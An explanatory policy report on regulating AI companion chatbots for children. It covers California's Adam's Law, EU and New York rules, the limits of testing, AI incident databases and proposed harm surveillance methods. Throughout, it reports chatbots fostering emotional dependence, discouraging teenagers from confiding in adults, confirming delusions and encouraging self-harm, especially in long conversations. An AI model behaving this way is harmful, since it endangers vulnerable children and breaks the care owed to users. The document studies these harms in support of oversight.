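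**Crisis protocol.** The chatbot must refer a child at risk of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. If the operator decides that there is a credible and imminent threat, it must notify a parent whose account is linked (unless that could put the child in serious danger), give the child a quick way to connect with the 988 crisis line, or do both. An operator can therefore comply without telling the parents. It has to notify a parent, where practicable, only if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

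Existing operators need their first independent audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years. They also need one before releasing a substantial modification if their own assessment shows an increased risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need audits until 2032. The operator chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the operator has followed its policies and the law, and reviews how it tested its safeguards. The attorney general receives a summary and can request the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. The law has two versions of the audit section, depending on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect, but both have the same dates and revenue threshold.

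Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. At $5,000 per child, the total would exceed the CPSC's $17.15 million limit for a series of violations if more than 3,430 children were affected. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over the crisis protocol, the default settings or the banned behaviors, but not over a missing risk assessment.

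California's enacted text ties risk assessments to releases, so a company that changes nothing for three years doesn't need a new one. Companies also don't have to publish their assessments. The public gets a general child safety policy and a high-level summary of each audit. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) inaccurately reported that California's operators must conduct and publish risk assessments every year.

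The law could also leave minors with fewer protections in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026, unless another law prevents this. It deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, such as the break reminder every three hours, and doesn't delay that deletion, so it would take effect on January 1, as California statutes normally do. The general duty to have a suicide and self-harm protocol remains.

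New York took a more direct approach in October 2026, when Governor Hochul signed a law prohibiting certain chatbot features for under-18s, including pretending to be human and building emotional dependency. Violations carry penalties of up to $25,000. The state does not have to judge a company's paperwork, but a prosecutor will have to show the difference between friendliness and building dependency.

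### One model update under the law

Suppose an operator has $800 million in annual revenue and 300,000 users under 18 in California. In October 2029 it wants to replace its chatbot's model with one that is warmer and better at long conversations. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The operator first decides whether a change is a substantial modification. A new model with a noticeably different manner almost certainly is. A small weekly adjustment might not be, so ten of them could add up to a large change without any one requiring an assessment.

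The operator then tests both models with simulated teenagers. In 20-message conversations, the old model discourages the user from confiding in an adult in 1 percent of tests, and the new model does so in 0.4 percent. In 300-message conversations, the rates are 2 percent for the old model and 5 percent for the new one. The operator adds a second AI system to check replies in long conversations, which lowers the new model's rate from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, and documents the change.

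The new model is still slightly worse than the old one in long conversations, so the operator needs an audit before release. If the second system had brought the rate down to 1.5 percent, it would be less clear whether the operator needed one, because the text doesn't specify whether to compare the risk before or after mitigation. In October 2027, the same operator would have needed the assessment and the mitigation but no audit.

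If the operator had tested only short conversations, it would have found that the new model was safer and avoided the audit. The law therefore gives companies a reason to test less thoroughly. The next regular audit might expose a weak assessment, but it could be almost two years away, and hundreds of thousands of children could have used the model by then.

After release, a 15-year-old tells the chatbot about a plan to overdose that night. The operator must provide a crisis referral and, if it judges the threat credible and imminent, either alert a linked parent or offer a direct connection to 988. If the operator had negligently skipped the risk assessment, a prosecutor could in theory seek $5,000 for each of the 300,000 children, or $1.5 billion. A court would surely award far less, and the law doesn't define which children count as affected by a missing assessment.

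### Mental health in European product law

The European Union addresses more directly whether a product can be unsafe because of its effect on a child's mind, the question that troubles the CPSC. Its General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires manufacturers to analyze a product's risks before selling it. Where relevant, they must consider its cybersecurity and its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". The preamble, which helps courts interpret the regulation but isn't binding, mentions the risks connected products pose to mental health, especially children's.

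A new Toy Safety Regulation, adopted in November 2025, goes further by including children's mental health, as well as their physical health, in its definition of a safe toy. Makers of digital toys must consider mental health in the safety assessment they carry out before sale. As under the older directive, a manufacturer can generally certify a toy itself only if published standards cover all the relevant requirements. No such standard seems to exist for a toy's conversation, so an independent body would probably have to examine an AI toy.

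These rules would have given a European regulator a clearer basis than the CPSC has for acting against a robot that makes a child feel guilty about leaving. But the toy regulation doesn't apply until August 2030, five months before California's ban ends. Until then, regulators must rely on the 2009 toy directive, which focuses on physical and chemical hazards, and on the general regulation for risks the directive doesn't cover. Neither the general regulation nor the toy regulation defines how much harm to mental health is too much, so the independent examiner would face the same problem the CPSC's staff faced in 2021.

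European product law also fits toys better than apps, because lawyers disagree about whether standalone software counts as a product under the general regulation. The EU's AI Act may be more useful for a chatbot on a phone. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm.

### What an assessment can miss in long conversations

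OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in longer ones. PIRG found the same pattern in toys. Short tests can therefore miss the most dangerous behavior, and they can miss it even if the safeguards don't weaken.

If each reply has a chance p of being seriously harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply among n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose p is one in 10,000. A ten-reply test conversation has a 0.1 percent chance of containing a harmful reply, and an assessor who runs 1,000 such tests has a 37 percent chance of finding none. A teenager who receives 1,000 replies over a few weeks has a 9.5 percent chance of seeing a harmful one. If p rises as the conversation goes on, the teenager's risk is higher, but the results of the short tests don't change.

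Longer tests help, and software can run them quickly by playing the part of a teenager and exchanging hundreds of messages in minutes. An operator can therefore test thousands of long conversations. But even if 1,000 long tests produced no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3 percent (with 95 percent confidence, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests). At that rate, a million such conversations with children a year would produce about 3,000 failures. The simulated teenagers may also write differently from real ones, who misspell words, make jokes and hint at things.

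Adam's Law partly avoids this problem by limiting how long conversations can get. Memory is off by default, so each session starts without the history of the last, somewhat like Miko 3 in 2025. The one-hour limit is less reassuring, since Kumma gave its worst replies in conversations of an hour or less. A parent can also turn the memory back on and lift the time limits, perhaps because a teenager has complained.

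Simulated conversations would not reveal some harms, because a simulated teenager can't lose sleep, quit a basketball team or stop confiding in friends. To detect growing dependence, researchers would have to follow real users over time, as Fang and colleagues did with adults for four weeks. Four weeks may be too short to detect a problem that takes a school year to develop, but it is a long time to delay a release in an industry where Google recently released four models in seven weeks.

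## How AI incidents are recorded now

Tests before release will miss some harms, so officials and researchers also need records of what happens afterward. Nonprofits and the OECD, an international organization of mostly wealthy countries, keep public records of AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. They find most cases in the news. Laws in Europe, California and New York require some companies to report incidents to officials, but few of these requirements would apply if a chatbot contributed to a child's injury.

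### Databases built from the news

Sean McGregor started work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes and nobody had a shared record of them. His model was the aviation industry, whose practice of studying and archiving its accidents he credits with much of the safety of air travel (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*).

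Anyone can send the database a news story or another public report. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already recorded, so a single entry may contain dozens of articles about the same death. Each entry gives details such as the date, the place, the type of technology, the severity of the harm and how people discovered the incident. Some entries also have labels from outside classification schemes, including one from MIT. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used a copy of the database with 1,365 incidents.

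The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, which Charlie Pownall started in 2019, records controversies as well as incidents. A controversy can be a public dispute about a system that has not hurt anyone. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and sort news stories from around the world. The hazards it covers are potential dangers, which can include near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

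All three depend heavily on stories that have already been published. A database that relies on news stories could not have included Juliana Peralta's case until her parents sued, 22 months after her death.

### Why the counts mislead

News coverage also affects which harms the databases contain. A teenager who gradually stops seeing friends, for example, is unlikely to make the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) warns that the databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or widespread harm.

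A rising count is hard to interpret because it combines three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per user × chance that a case reaches the database

The OECD's count of AI incidents rose by almost 50 percent between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). That figure alone doesn't show whether AI became more dangerous, because the count also depends on how many people use AI and what share of cases reach the news. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and harms one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people. If one case in ten reaches the news, a database built from news reports gains ten entries. The next year the chatbot has 20 million users and harms one in 200,000, which is again 100 people. But reporters are now more interested in chatbots and cover 15 percent of the cases, so the database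 gains 15 entries even though the risk to each user has halved.

Mengesha and colleagues ran into a worse problem when they tried to count conversations in which an American user sought support over suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. They had a language model search the AI Incident Database. It found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were about individuals, three were about safety tests, and three drew on general statements, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI.

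The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, which taken literally is at least a 5,000-fold increase. Almost all of the increase presumably comes from the general statements, one of which was an OpenAI figure about its users. The number of entries about individuals only tripled, from two to six, and publicity around the Garcia and Raine lawsuits could explain that even if the chatbots did not change. The entries are more useful as a minimum, since there were at least as many cases as people documented.

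### Would a company have to report a child's injury?

Companies could fill some of these gaps if the law made them report what they know. Suppose a 15-year-old takes an overdose after months of conversations with a companion chatbot, survives, and tells the chatbot about it a week later. The operator's staff read the message. The table shows what each law would require if the teenager lived where it applies.

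| Law | Report of this injury? | Recipient | Deadline | Duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not for a chatbot app; possibly for an AI toy | National authority | 15 days | December 2027; August 2028 for toys |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Possibly | EU AI Office | 15 days, under a voluntary code | August 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | No | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
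| RAISE Act (New York) | No | State of New York | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| SB 243 (California) | No, but a crisis referral would add to a yearly total | Office of Suicide Prevention | Up to about 18 months | July 2027 |
| Adam's Law (California) | Not to the state | A parent, if practicable | As soon as practicable | July 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Serious incidents include serious harm to a person's health, and deaths have a shorter reporting deadline of ten days. Companion chatbots are not on the act's list of high-risk uses. An AI toy might count as high-risk, because the act also applies that label to AI in certain products that need an independent safety assessment. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that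 year to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

Article 55 is more promising for a chatbot. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind the best-known chatbots, to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 15 days for serious harm to health and 10 days for a death. If the 15-year-old lived in France and used a chatbot run by the maker of its model, the company might have to report the overdose. But it could argue that its model did not lead to the overdose, as OpenAI has argued about Adam Raine's death.

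Many companion apps license a model from another company. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Article 55 puts the duty to report on the model's provider, not on the app operator that deploys it. The operator has the conversations, but the provider may never hear about an injury. Even when reports arrive, no EU body has to combine or publish them.

The American laws on the most capable models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, would not help. They apply to a handful of developers and cover security breaches, loss of control over a model and catastrophic harm. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One teenager's overdose falls far below that threshold. Fifty separate suicides over a year probably wouldn't meet it either, because they would not be a single incident.

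### SB 243's yearly totals

From July 1, 2027, California's SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts, but they do not have to report individual cases. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, the reports must not identify users, and the office must post data from them on its website.

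Readers can learn little about injuries from a total of this kind. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine more than 100 referrals. An SB 243 report would include them in the company's total without showing that they went to one boy or that he died. If a chatbot never detected that a user was in danger, that user's case would add nothing to the total. An operator that improved its detection would report more referrals, which might look like a worsening problem. The reports are also slow, since a referral made in January 2027 would not appear until July 2028.

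The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, urged legislators to let SB 243 operate for a while before adding another law. TechNet, a technology trade group, asked them to harmonize Adam's Law with SB 243 and complained that there was "no empirical record" for judging the earlier law. That was true, but the record SB 243 will create is mostly a count of referrals, so legislators could not have used it to tell whether fewer children were getting hurt.

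### The incident provisions of Adam's Law

From July 2027, an operator that allows children to use its chatbot must give outsiders a way to report incidents involving a risk to children's safety. For example, a teacher who saw a disturbing exchange on a pupil's phone could report it to the operator. The enacted text on GovBuddy does not require the operator to reply, investigate, count the reports or pass them on.

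Consumers will also be able to complain to the attorney general, who must set up a system for this by January 1, 2028. The law's one sentence on this system doesn't make clear whether anyone else will be able to read the complaints. Nothing in the text gives the attorney general regular access to the reports that operators receive, although Senator Padilla's office described the bill's incident reporting mechanism as "overseen by the Attorney General".

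An operator must notify a parent when it knows that its chatbot's conversations led a child to die or seriously self-harm. In these cases, it must also store any conversation that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years in an exportable form. It may not delete the child's account during that time. The duty to keep records also applies after the operator has warned a parent about an imminent threat.

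The three-year retention period is longer than the two years California normally gives a family to sue over a death, so the evidence should still exist when a lawyer asks for it. Parents can also still use the state's privacy law to request a child's data. But Adam's Law doesn't create a new right to read the messages, so a Californian parent in Megan Garcia's position might still have to go to court. The operator may also be free to discard months of conversations that never mention self-harm, even if they show a child becoming increasingly dependent on the chatbot.

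This rule depends entirely on what the operator knows. The operator has no duty to find out whether a child who suddenly stopped logging in has died. A company that denies its chatbot caused a child's death could also say it does not know that the conversations caused it.

The enacted chapter does not require an operator to report a child's death to the state, even if the operator has the child's messages on its servers. By comparison, section 15(b) gives a treadmill maker 24 hours to tell the CPSC once the evidence shows a dangerous defect. The operator needs to tell only the parents, who will almost always know of the death already, so the attorney general would have to learn of it from a complaint, a lawsuit or the news. Audits might eventually reveal a pattern, but existing operators have until 2029 to complete the first ones, and auditors are required to describe policies, safeguards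 and tests but not to list injuries.

### What the legislature removed in August 2026

Earlier versions of the bill would have made much more information public. Under the version of April 28, 2026, people who reported an incident to an operator would have been able to read summaries of other people's reports, according to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis. The attorney general would have published an annual report from 2028 and given qualified researchers access to anonymized audit data. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis, the annual report would have summarized every audit and covered common failings, new risks to children and advice for parents.

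These provisions were still in the bill on June 25. The Assembly then amended it on August 17 and again on August 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), and the enacted text contains none of these provisions. GovBuddy's summary of the law still mentions the annual report, but it describes an earlier version. An operator now has to post only a high-level summary of each audit on its own website, so researchers comparing companies will have to collect the summaries one by one.

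The legislative history doesn't give a reason for the cuts. Cost may have been one, since the Senate committee expected the annual report to bring "major costs annually" for the attorney general. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had also objected to the bill's risk assessments, arguing in part that publishing confidential analyses could make companies less candid and invite lawsuits. Similar worries may have counted against the annual report.

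Losing access to other people's incident reports probably hurts early detection the most. With that access, a mother worried about how a chatbot spoke to her son could have checked whether other parents had seen the same thing, much as she can for other products on SaferProducts.gov. The annual report and the researchers' data would mainly have covered audits, so they would have been less useful for spotting a new kind of injury.

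The June version also required operators to consider data from actual use when they assessed risks to children, but the enacted text does not. An operator could therefore meet the explicit terms of the risk assessment without looking at the incidents people had reported to it, although ignoring them would make it harder to argue later that a harm was unforeseeable.

### Testing the rules against 480 incidents

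Mumtaz and colleagues looked for signs that companies follow the rules that apply after a product's release. They took incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases with little bearing on the question, leaving 480. They then used software to search the reports for evidence of compliance with nine provisions: two from the EU AI Act, two from the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), and five from a voluntary framework by the US standards agency NIST.

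| Finding | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the monitoring in Article 72 of the AI Act | 77.1% |
| No evidence of a serious incident report under Article 73 | 82.9% of those the researchers judged it to cover |
| Evidence of continuous monitoring, as in the NIST framework | 9.4% |
| Evidence of a recall, suspension or withdrawal | 57.5% |
| Too little evidence to judge compliance with the GDPR | 92.2% of the 219 it covered |

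The figure for withdrawals shows that companies often act, but Mumtaz and colleagues found that they typically did so only after the harm had happened and outsiders had pressured them.

The study can't show that companies broke the law. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, after many of these incidents occurred, and many took place outside Europe. The method also relies on keywords in published reports, so it would miss a confidential report to a regulator that no journalist heard about. The 82.9 percent figure therefore measures how often there is no public evidence that a company reported an incident.

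Mumtaz and colleagues emphasize most how the 480 incidents were discovered. Companies found only 24 through their own monitoring, and the rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits. Of the incidents companies found, 87.5 percent showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3 percent of the rest. The researchers acknowledge that 24 is a small sample and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways.

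A more serious problem is that the comparison is nearly circular. The researchers judged whether a company was monitoring its system partly by how the incident came to light, so a company that found a problem through its own monitoring was almost bound to score well. The finding that outsiders discovered 95 percent of the incidents doesn't have this flaw, but it comes from a database that would miss most problems that companies found and fixed quietly.

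### Why companies and governments collect so little

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 percent of them, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

Companies have the most information about incidents and, in McGregor's view, the strongest reason not to write it down. A person who sues for damages has to prove harm, and an incident report is a record of harm. If a company's engineers describe how a chatbot failed a child, a plaintiff's lawyer can demand the document. McGregor thinks companies have become more afraid of this since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. Many companies do collect complaints and bug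 reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that a reporting duty could lead to lawsuits. He also thought that broad requirements would burden developers and produce little useful information, and preferred a focus on critical incidents. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, replied that reporting reduces legal risk. A company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and one that reported incidents, learned from other companies' reports and improved its product has documents to prove it.

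Jeanmarie's argument works only for a company that acted on what it learned. If a company recorded a danger and did nothing, as Remington did with its rifles, the report would be evidence that it knew. But staying silent protects a chatbot operator less than it would protect a gunmaker, because the conversations are already on the operator's servers and a court can order it to produce them. Without an incident report, a company might more easily say that no one understood the danger, but that defense is weak if its own software flagged the messages, as the Raines allege OpenAI's did.

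Companies also have a commercial reason to share data. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good public statistics, customers will blame the whole industry for the harm done by its least responsible company. In aviation, by contrast, passengers can find out how safe flying is per mile.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make chatbots safer. It would also keep the evidence from injured families and from regulators, who would then have little chance of noticing that several companies had the same problem.

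Governments have political reasons for collecting so little. Officials have gathered reports of software security flaws for decades, and companies mostly accept this because it helps them too. Reports of injuries can expose powerful companies to lawsuits, and McGregor notes that the CPSC's authority to collect and publish such data was hard to win and is still in dispute. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and begin work toward federal reporting. McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, where agreement is easiest, and add other harms later. A government that did this would probably receive reports of security incidents, such as stolen models, years before it received reports of injuries to children.

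## What a proactive surveillance system for AI harm would need

A system for finding injuries to children before a lawsuit or a news story reveals them would need seven parts:

1. A case definition, so that everyone counts the same thing
2. Several sources of cases, because each one misses some
3. Exposure data, to turn counts into rates
4. Reports of near misses
5. Investigators who can find out what happened
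6. Publication of the findings
7. A body with the power to act on them

Drug regulators and aviation authorities have working versions of most of these. For chatbots, every part is either missing or incomplete.

### Deciding what counts as a case

"Harm from a chatbot" is too vague to count. Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts first write a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. For example, how many Americans under 18 who used a companion chatbot in 2026 received a reply that encouraged self-harm? If the question covered only suicides by teenagers, analysts would find few cases that fit and many that nearly did, such as suicide attempts or the deaths of adults. Many near fits suggest that the question is too narrow.

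*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing definitions of an AI incident conflict. The OECD and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near harm. Nobody has settled whether one fault that appears in 5,000 conversations is one incident or 5,000. Classifying a single case can be hard too. The coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, put a system's bad output and a user's over-reliance in separate categories. The case of a teenager who became dependent on a chatbot and then followed its dangerous advice would fit both. Under the rules, coders choose the point where harm first occurred, but a news story may not reveal it.

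Companies can also exploit a badly drafted definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine American industries and describes a gap in some states' data breach laws. The laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the gap received 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about breaches.

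A chatbot law would have a similar gap if it required operators to report only injuries the chatbot had caused, because an operator could avoid reporting by denying causation. A better trigger would be something the operator can check, such as a conversation about self-harm followed within 30 days by news of the user's death or serious injury.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, advises starting with a narrow set of harms. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence et al.) gives the same advice, because broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with minor reports. But a narrow list would miss harms that develop slowly, such as dependence. Parents and doctors should therefore be able to report anything, even if companies have to report only serious injuries.

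### Where the cases would come from

| Source | What exists | What is missing | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | NEISS and its planned replacement, NEISS-R | A routine question about chatbots and a code for the answer | Patients may not mention the chatbot |
| Poison centers | Records of calls about overdoses | The same question and code | Callers need urgent advice, so staff may skip the question |
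| Crisis lines | Counselors who talk to people at risk | An agreed way to record chatbot use | Callers may hang up if they fear a record |
| Coroners | Investigations of sudden deaths | A routine check of the dead person's chatbot accounts | Phones may be locked, and practice varies from place to place |
| Schools | Counselors and teachers who notice changes in pupils | A body that compares reports from different schools | Staff may blame a chatbot for unrelated unhappiness |
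| Users and parents | In California, reports to operators from July 2027 | A public database of those reports | Publicity can change what people report |
| Company logs | Conversations and automated flags | Access for outsiders | The operator decides what to look for |

Aviation shows the value of using several sources. Airports and airlines report collisions between aircraft and wildlife to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and one study estimated that 91 percent of collisions involving commercial aircraft reach the FAA's systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7 percent of all reports and add details to another 7 percent that others also filed.

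A government complaint form would probably miss most chatbot cases. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with products, in which 81 percent had told the retailer or service provider and only 10 percent had told a government agency. A surveillance system would therefore need companies to pass on the complaints they receive.

Searching company logs would not be enough either. In a study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3 percent of the faults in generative AI cloud services, and automated monitors caught the rest. Those faults were technical, so software should find them more easily than a child's growing dependence.

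Voluntary reports can still supply details that no log contains. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 accounts of mental health harm from an online survey, 90 of them from relatives, friends or partners. Many described delusions that the chatbot had seemed to confirm. Participants volunteered, so the accounts can't show how common such harm is. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes a permanent channel for such reports, modeled on Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors report suspected side effects of medicines.

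### What OpenAI's estimate measures

The most detailed public figures on chatbots and suicide risk come from a company, OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied this to roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people a week.

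This estimate measures exposure. It counts people who showed signs of suicide risk while using ChatGPT, not people whom ChatGPT harmed, and it doesn't show how many later attempted suicide. It doesn't separate teenagers from adults. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but that figure includes implicit signs, so the two are not directly comparable.

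The software that finds these conversations misses some and wrongly flags others. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The invented numbers below show how two very different situations could produce the same count of flagged users. In both, the software catches 80 percent of the people who show signs of planning, but it wrongly flags 0.07 percent of everyone else in the first and 0.006 percent in the second.

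| | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Users who really show signs | 800,000 | 1,440,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 640,000 | 1,152,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | About 560,000 | About 48,000 |
| Total flagged | About 1.2 million | About 1.2 million |
| Missed | 160,000 | 288,000 |

OpenAI may have corrected its estimate for such errors, but its post gives neither error rate.

The post also doesn't state how often ChatGPT replied badly. It reports that updates reduced the rate of replies falling short of OpenAI's standards on suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65 percent. If 10 percent of the 1.2 million people had received such a reply each week before the updates, 42,000 a week still would afterward, compared with 4,200 if only 1 percent had. OpenAI's test scores don't show the actual rate, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for those tests.

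Outsiders need access to check all of this. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly as its definitions and methods developed, and that later figures might not be comparable. If the company reported 0.10 percent next year, outsiders could not tell whether fewer users were suicidal, the definition had become stricter or the software was missing more cases.

Independent clinicians could find false alarms fairly quickly by reviewing a random sample of flagged conversations with names removed. Missed cases are much harder to find, because a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users in the second situation above would contain only about four. Reviewers would have to run a second, more sensitive detector on the company's data to find likely misses, and they would need the company's permission or a law requiring the company to allow it.

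OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the estimate, since a company that publishes nothing avoids the headlines. In a 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 14 major developers averaged 15 percent for openness about the effects of their models after release, their lowest score in any area. A law could remove the disadvantage of publishing by requiring every large operator to report the same figures, by age group and under the same definition.

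California already does something similar for self-driving cars. Companies testing them on public roads must report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports, month by month, with incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on the news. The correlation was only 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the news was a very poor guide to how often the cars crashed.

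### Learning from near misses

Most safety incidents do no harm. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. In a near miss involving a chatbot, the chatbot might advise a 14-year-old to hide a suicide plan from the family, but the child's sister reads the message in time. Another near miss might be a failed crisis referral that engineers notice and fix before anyone at risk sees it.

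Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. The best-known model for such a system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975. Pilots and others send the reports to NASA, which removes identifying details. With some exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration can't use the reports to punish the people who sent them.

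A teenager may not realize that a chatbot's reply was dangerous, whereas a pilot knows when two aircraft have come too close. Most reports of chatbot near misses would therefore have to come from companies searching their own logs. If companies forwarded every flagged conversation, the agency could receive more than a million a week from OpenAI alone. It could instead ask for a random sample, plus every conversation in which the chatbot broke the company's own rules on self-harm. It should not rank companies by the number of reports, because those that searched more thoroughly would report more cases and look less safe.

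### Finding a signal in the reports

Drug regulators often receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took the drug. They can still compare the types of complaint that different drugs attract. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, explain the standard methods, including the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

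PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the side effect, and b is the number of other reports about that drug. The letters c and d stand for the same two counts for all other drugs. A PRR of 1 means the side effect makes up the same share of reports for this drug as for the others.

Suppose an agency collects complaints about chatbots and wants to know whether one app, App X, encourages self-harm unusually often.

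| | Encouraged self-harm | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| App X | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| All other apps | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

Self-harm accounts for 6 percent of complaints about App X and 2 percent of complaints about other apps, so the PRR is 3. Under a common rule, a result counts as a signal if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic, which tests whether chance could explain the difference, is at least 4. The chi-square statistic for App X is about 10.9, so the result meets all three criteria.

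Publicity could produce the same result without any change in the app. Suppose the agency had four self-harm complaints about App X and the same 188 others before a widely reported lawsuit over a suicide. The PRR was then about 1. The lawsuit prompts eight more parents to report conversations that took place months earlier, and the PRR rises to 3. Drug safety researchers call this notoriety bias. Analysts can look for it by sorting complaints by conversation date instead of report date, and by checking whether the signal existed before the publicity.

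The method can also miss a real danger. If App X received another 400 complaints about billing, complaints about self-harm would fall to 2 percent of its total and the PRR to 1. And because the method compares apps with one another, a harm equally common in all of them would produce no signal.

Cutroneo and colleagues stress that a high PRR measures reporting rather than risk, and that experts must then read the individual reports. The PRR is most useful for deciding which reports to read first. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, which compares large drug and vaccine databases, notes that differences in reporting culture can also affect how many signals a database produces.

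### Estimating the cases nobody reported

If two sources record some of the same cases, analysts can use the overlap to estimate how many cases both missed. The simplest formula is

total cases = (cases in source 1 × cases in source 2) ÷ cases in both

Suppose crisis lines in one state record 60 chatbot-related cases in a year, hospitals record 40, and 12 people appear in both. Hospitals recorded 12 of the crisis lines' 60 cases, or 20 percent. If hospitals record 20 percent of all cases, their 40 cases imply a total of 200. The two sources together recorded 88 different people, so about 112 are missing from both.

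Researchers apply more elaborate versions of this idea to other hidden events. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses which systems reported each known incident to estimate how many others went unreported. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) examines when the approach works for incomplete logs of AI agents' actions.

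The simple formula assumes that appearing in one source doesn't affect a person's chance of appearing in the other. Crisis counselors send some callers to the hospital, which breaks this assumption. If referrals raised the overlap from 12 to 24, the estimate would fall to 100, even though the true number had not changed. Matching errors have the opposite effect. If analysts missed four of the 12 shared cases because of misspelled names, the estimate would rise to 300. A teenager who tells nobody and never needs a doctor has almost no chance of appearing in either source, so the method can't reliably count such cases.

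### Investigating a single case

Someone has to investigate reports that look serious. For chatbots, this job currently falls mostly to coroners and lawyers. In transportation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no power to regulate the companies involved. Wei and Heim think companies are more willing to cooperate because of this independence and because they may get to see the information investigators gather.

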